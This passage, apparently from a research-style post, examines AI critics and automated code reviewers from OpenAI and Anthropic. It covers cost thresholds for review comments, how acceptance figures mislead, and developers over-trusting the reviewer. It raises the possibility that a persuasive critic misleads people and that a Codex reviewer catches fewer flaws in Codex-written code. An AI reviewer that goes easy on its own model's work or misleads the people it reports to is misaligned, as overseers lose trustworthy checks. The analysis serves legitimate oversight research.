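### Stronger assistants and more persuasive ones

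The CriticGPT results don't show how much a critic's strength matters to the person using it. They include preference rates for people helped by CriticGPT, but not for people helped by the weaker ChatGPT. The comparison of critics of different sizes covers only critiques they wrote without human help.

Khan and colleagues provide more direct evidence on persuasiveness in their 2024 study of debate, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about short stories they had not read, and their answers tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

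This is encouraging, but it may not apply to a single critic. In a debate, a second model has an incentive to attack false claims, and a more persuasive opponent should be better at it. A person who reads only one critique has to find its mistakes alone, so a more persuasive critic could mislead them.

### Code reviewers in daily use

By late 2025, developers were using critics in their ordinary work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its programming agent. The reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole codebase and run the code. With these abilities, a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

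OpenAI deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs to keep false alarms down, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

P is the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it and F the cost of a false alarm. The comment is worth making if

P > (V + F) / (S + F)

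As critics begin to find subtler bugs, they may need to be right more often to be worth reading, because their claims take longer to check. Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The critic should then comment if it is at least 33% likely to be right. If checking takes 40 minutes instead, the threshold rises to 73%.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz says that more than once she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right. She also says that experienced engineers hired to evaluate the reviewer found it very hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Their ratings are therefore less certain, including those behind the claim in OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that comments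 from the specially trained GPT-5-Codex were less often incorrect or unimportant than GPT-5's.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar product, in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and check one another's findings to filter out false alarms. A person still decides whether to approve the change. In one case, the product flagged a one-line edit that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

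| Measure | OpenAI (2025) | Anthropic (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How often there were comments | On 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex | On 54% of pull requests, up from 16% before the reviewer |
| Comments that led to a code change | 52.7% | Not given |
| Developers' reactions | Over 80% positive | Under 1% of findings marked incorrect |

### What acceptance figures leave out

None of these figures measures the false-alarm rate. A comment that a developer doesn't act on may be false, but it may also be true and unimportant, or describe something to fix later. A developer may also make a harmless change in response to a mistaken comment. The 52.7% therefore shows only that developers found about half the comments worth acting on.

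Anthropic's figure of under 1% is even harder to interpret. A spokesperson told the technology news site VentureBeat that "marked incorrect" means an engineer closed the comment without fixing the problem. By that definition, the figure would leave out false findings that engineers ignored and include true ones that they chose not to fix.

Reactions are also voluntary, so the developers who give them may not be typical. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each finding and uses the counts to tune its reviewer. This could reduce the reviewer's useless comments. But developers may reward a false comment that sounds convincing, which is the same problem as when a critic is trained on contractors' ratings.

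OpenAI's figures also show that developers changed the code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests, but only 46% of its comments on pull requests written by Codex. Since the reviewer is also Codex, the difference could mean that it is worse at finding flaws in its own model's work. The difference could also arise because the two kinds of pull request involve different tasks, or because developers respond differently to comments on code they didn't write.

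A controlled test by Trębacz and colleagues supports this. They collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and a person had confirmed, then measured how many the current reviewer caught with different amounts of computation. It caught many even with a small budget, but consistently caught a larger share in human-written code than in code by Codex. Cutting the budget also reduced the share it caught more for Codex's code. The test set left out any problem that the earlier reviewer had missed, so it doesn't measure what share of all bugs the current one finds.

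Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. They also report that fewer approved changes later needed bug fixes, but give no figures. The reviewer may have caused the decline, but the models that wrote the code and OpenAI's other checks could also have improved over the same period.

### When people stop checking

Trębacz reports that some developers already rely on the reviewer to verify their code and may treat its approval as proof that a change is safe. This can cancel out the benefit of a better critic. Suppose that a person working alone catches 50% of bugs and a critic catches 60%. If they miss bugs independently and the person accepts every true comment, together they catch

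1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80%

If a stronger critic catches 75% of bugs but the person reviewing the code stops looking for them, only 75% are caught. This can be fewer than a weaker critic and an attentive person would catch together. OpenAI recommends using Codex as an additional reviewer rather than a replacement for human review, but that isn't evidence of how carefully people still read the code.

A developer could measure the combined effect by randomly withholding the reviewer's comments on some pull requests and counting the bugs that surface later. Randomly assigning an older reviewer model to some pull requests and a newer one to others would show whether a stronger critic prevents more bugs. To measure false alarms, independent engineers would also need to check a random sample of comments, including ones that developers ignored.
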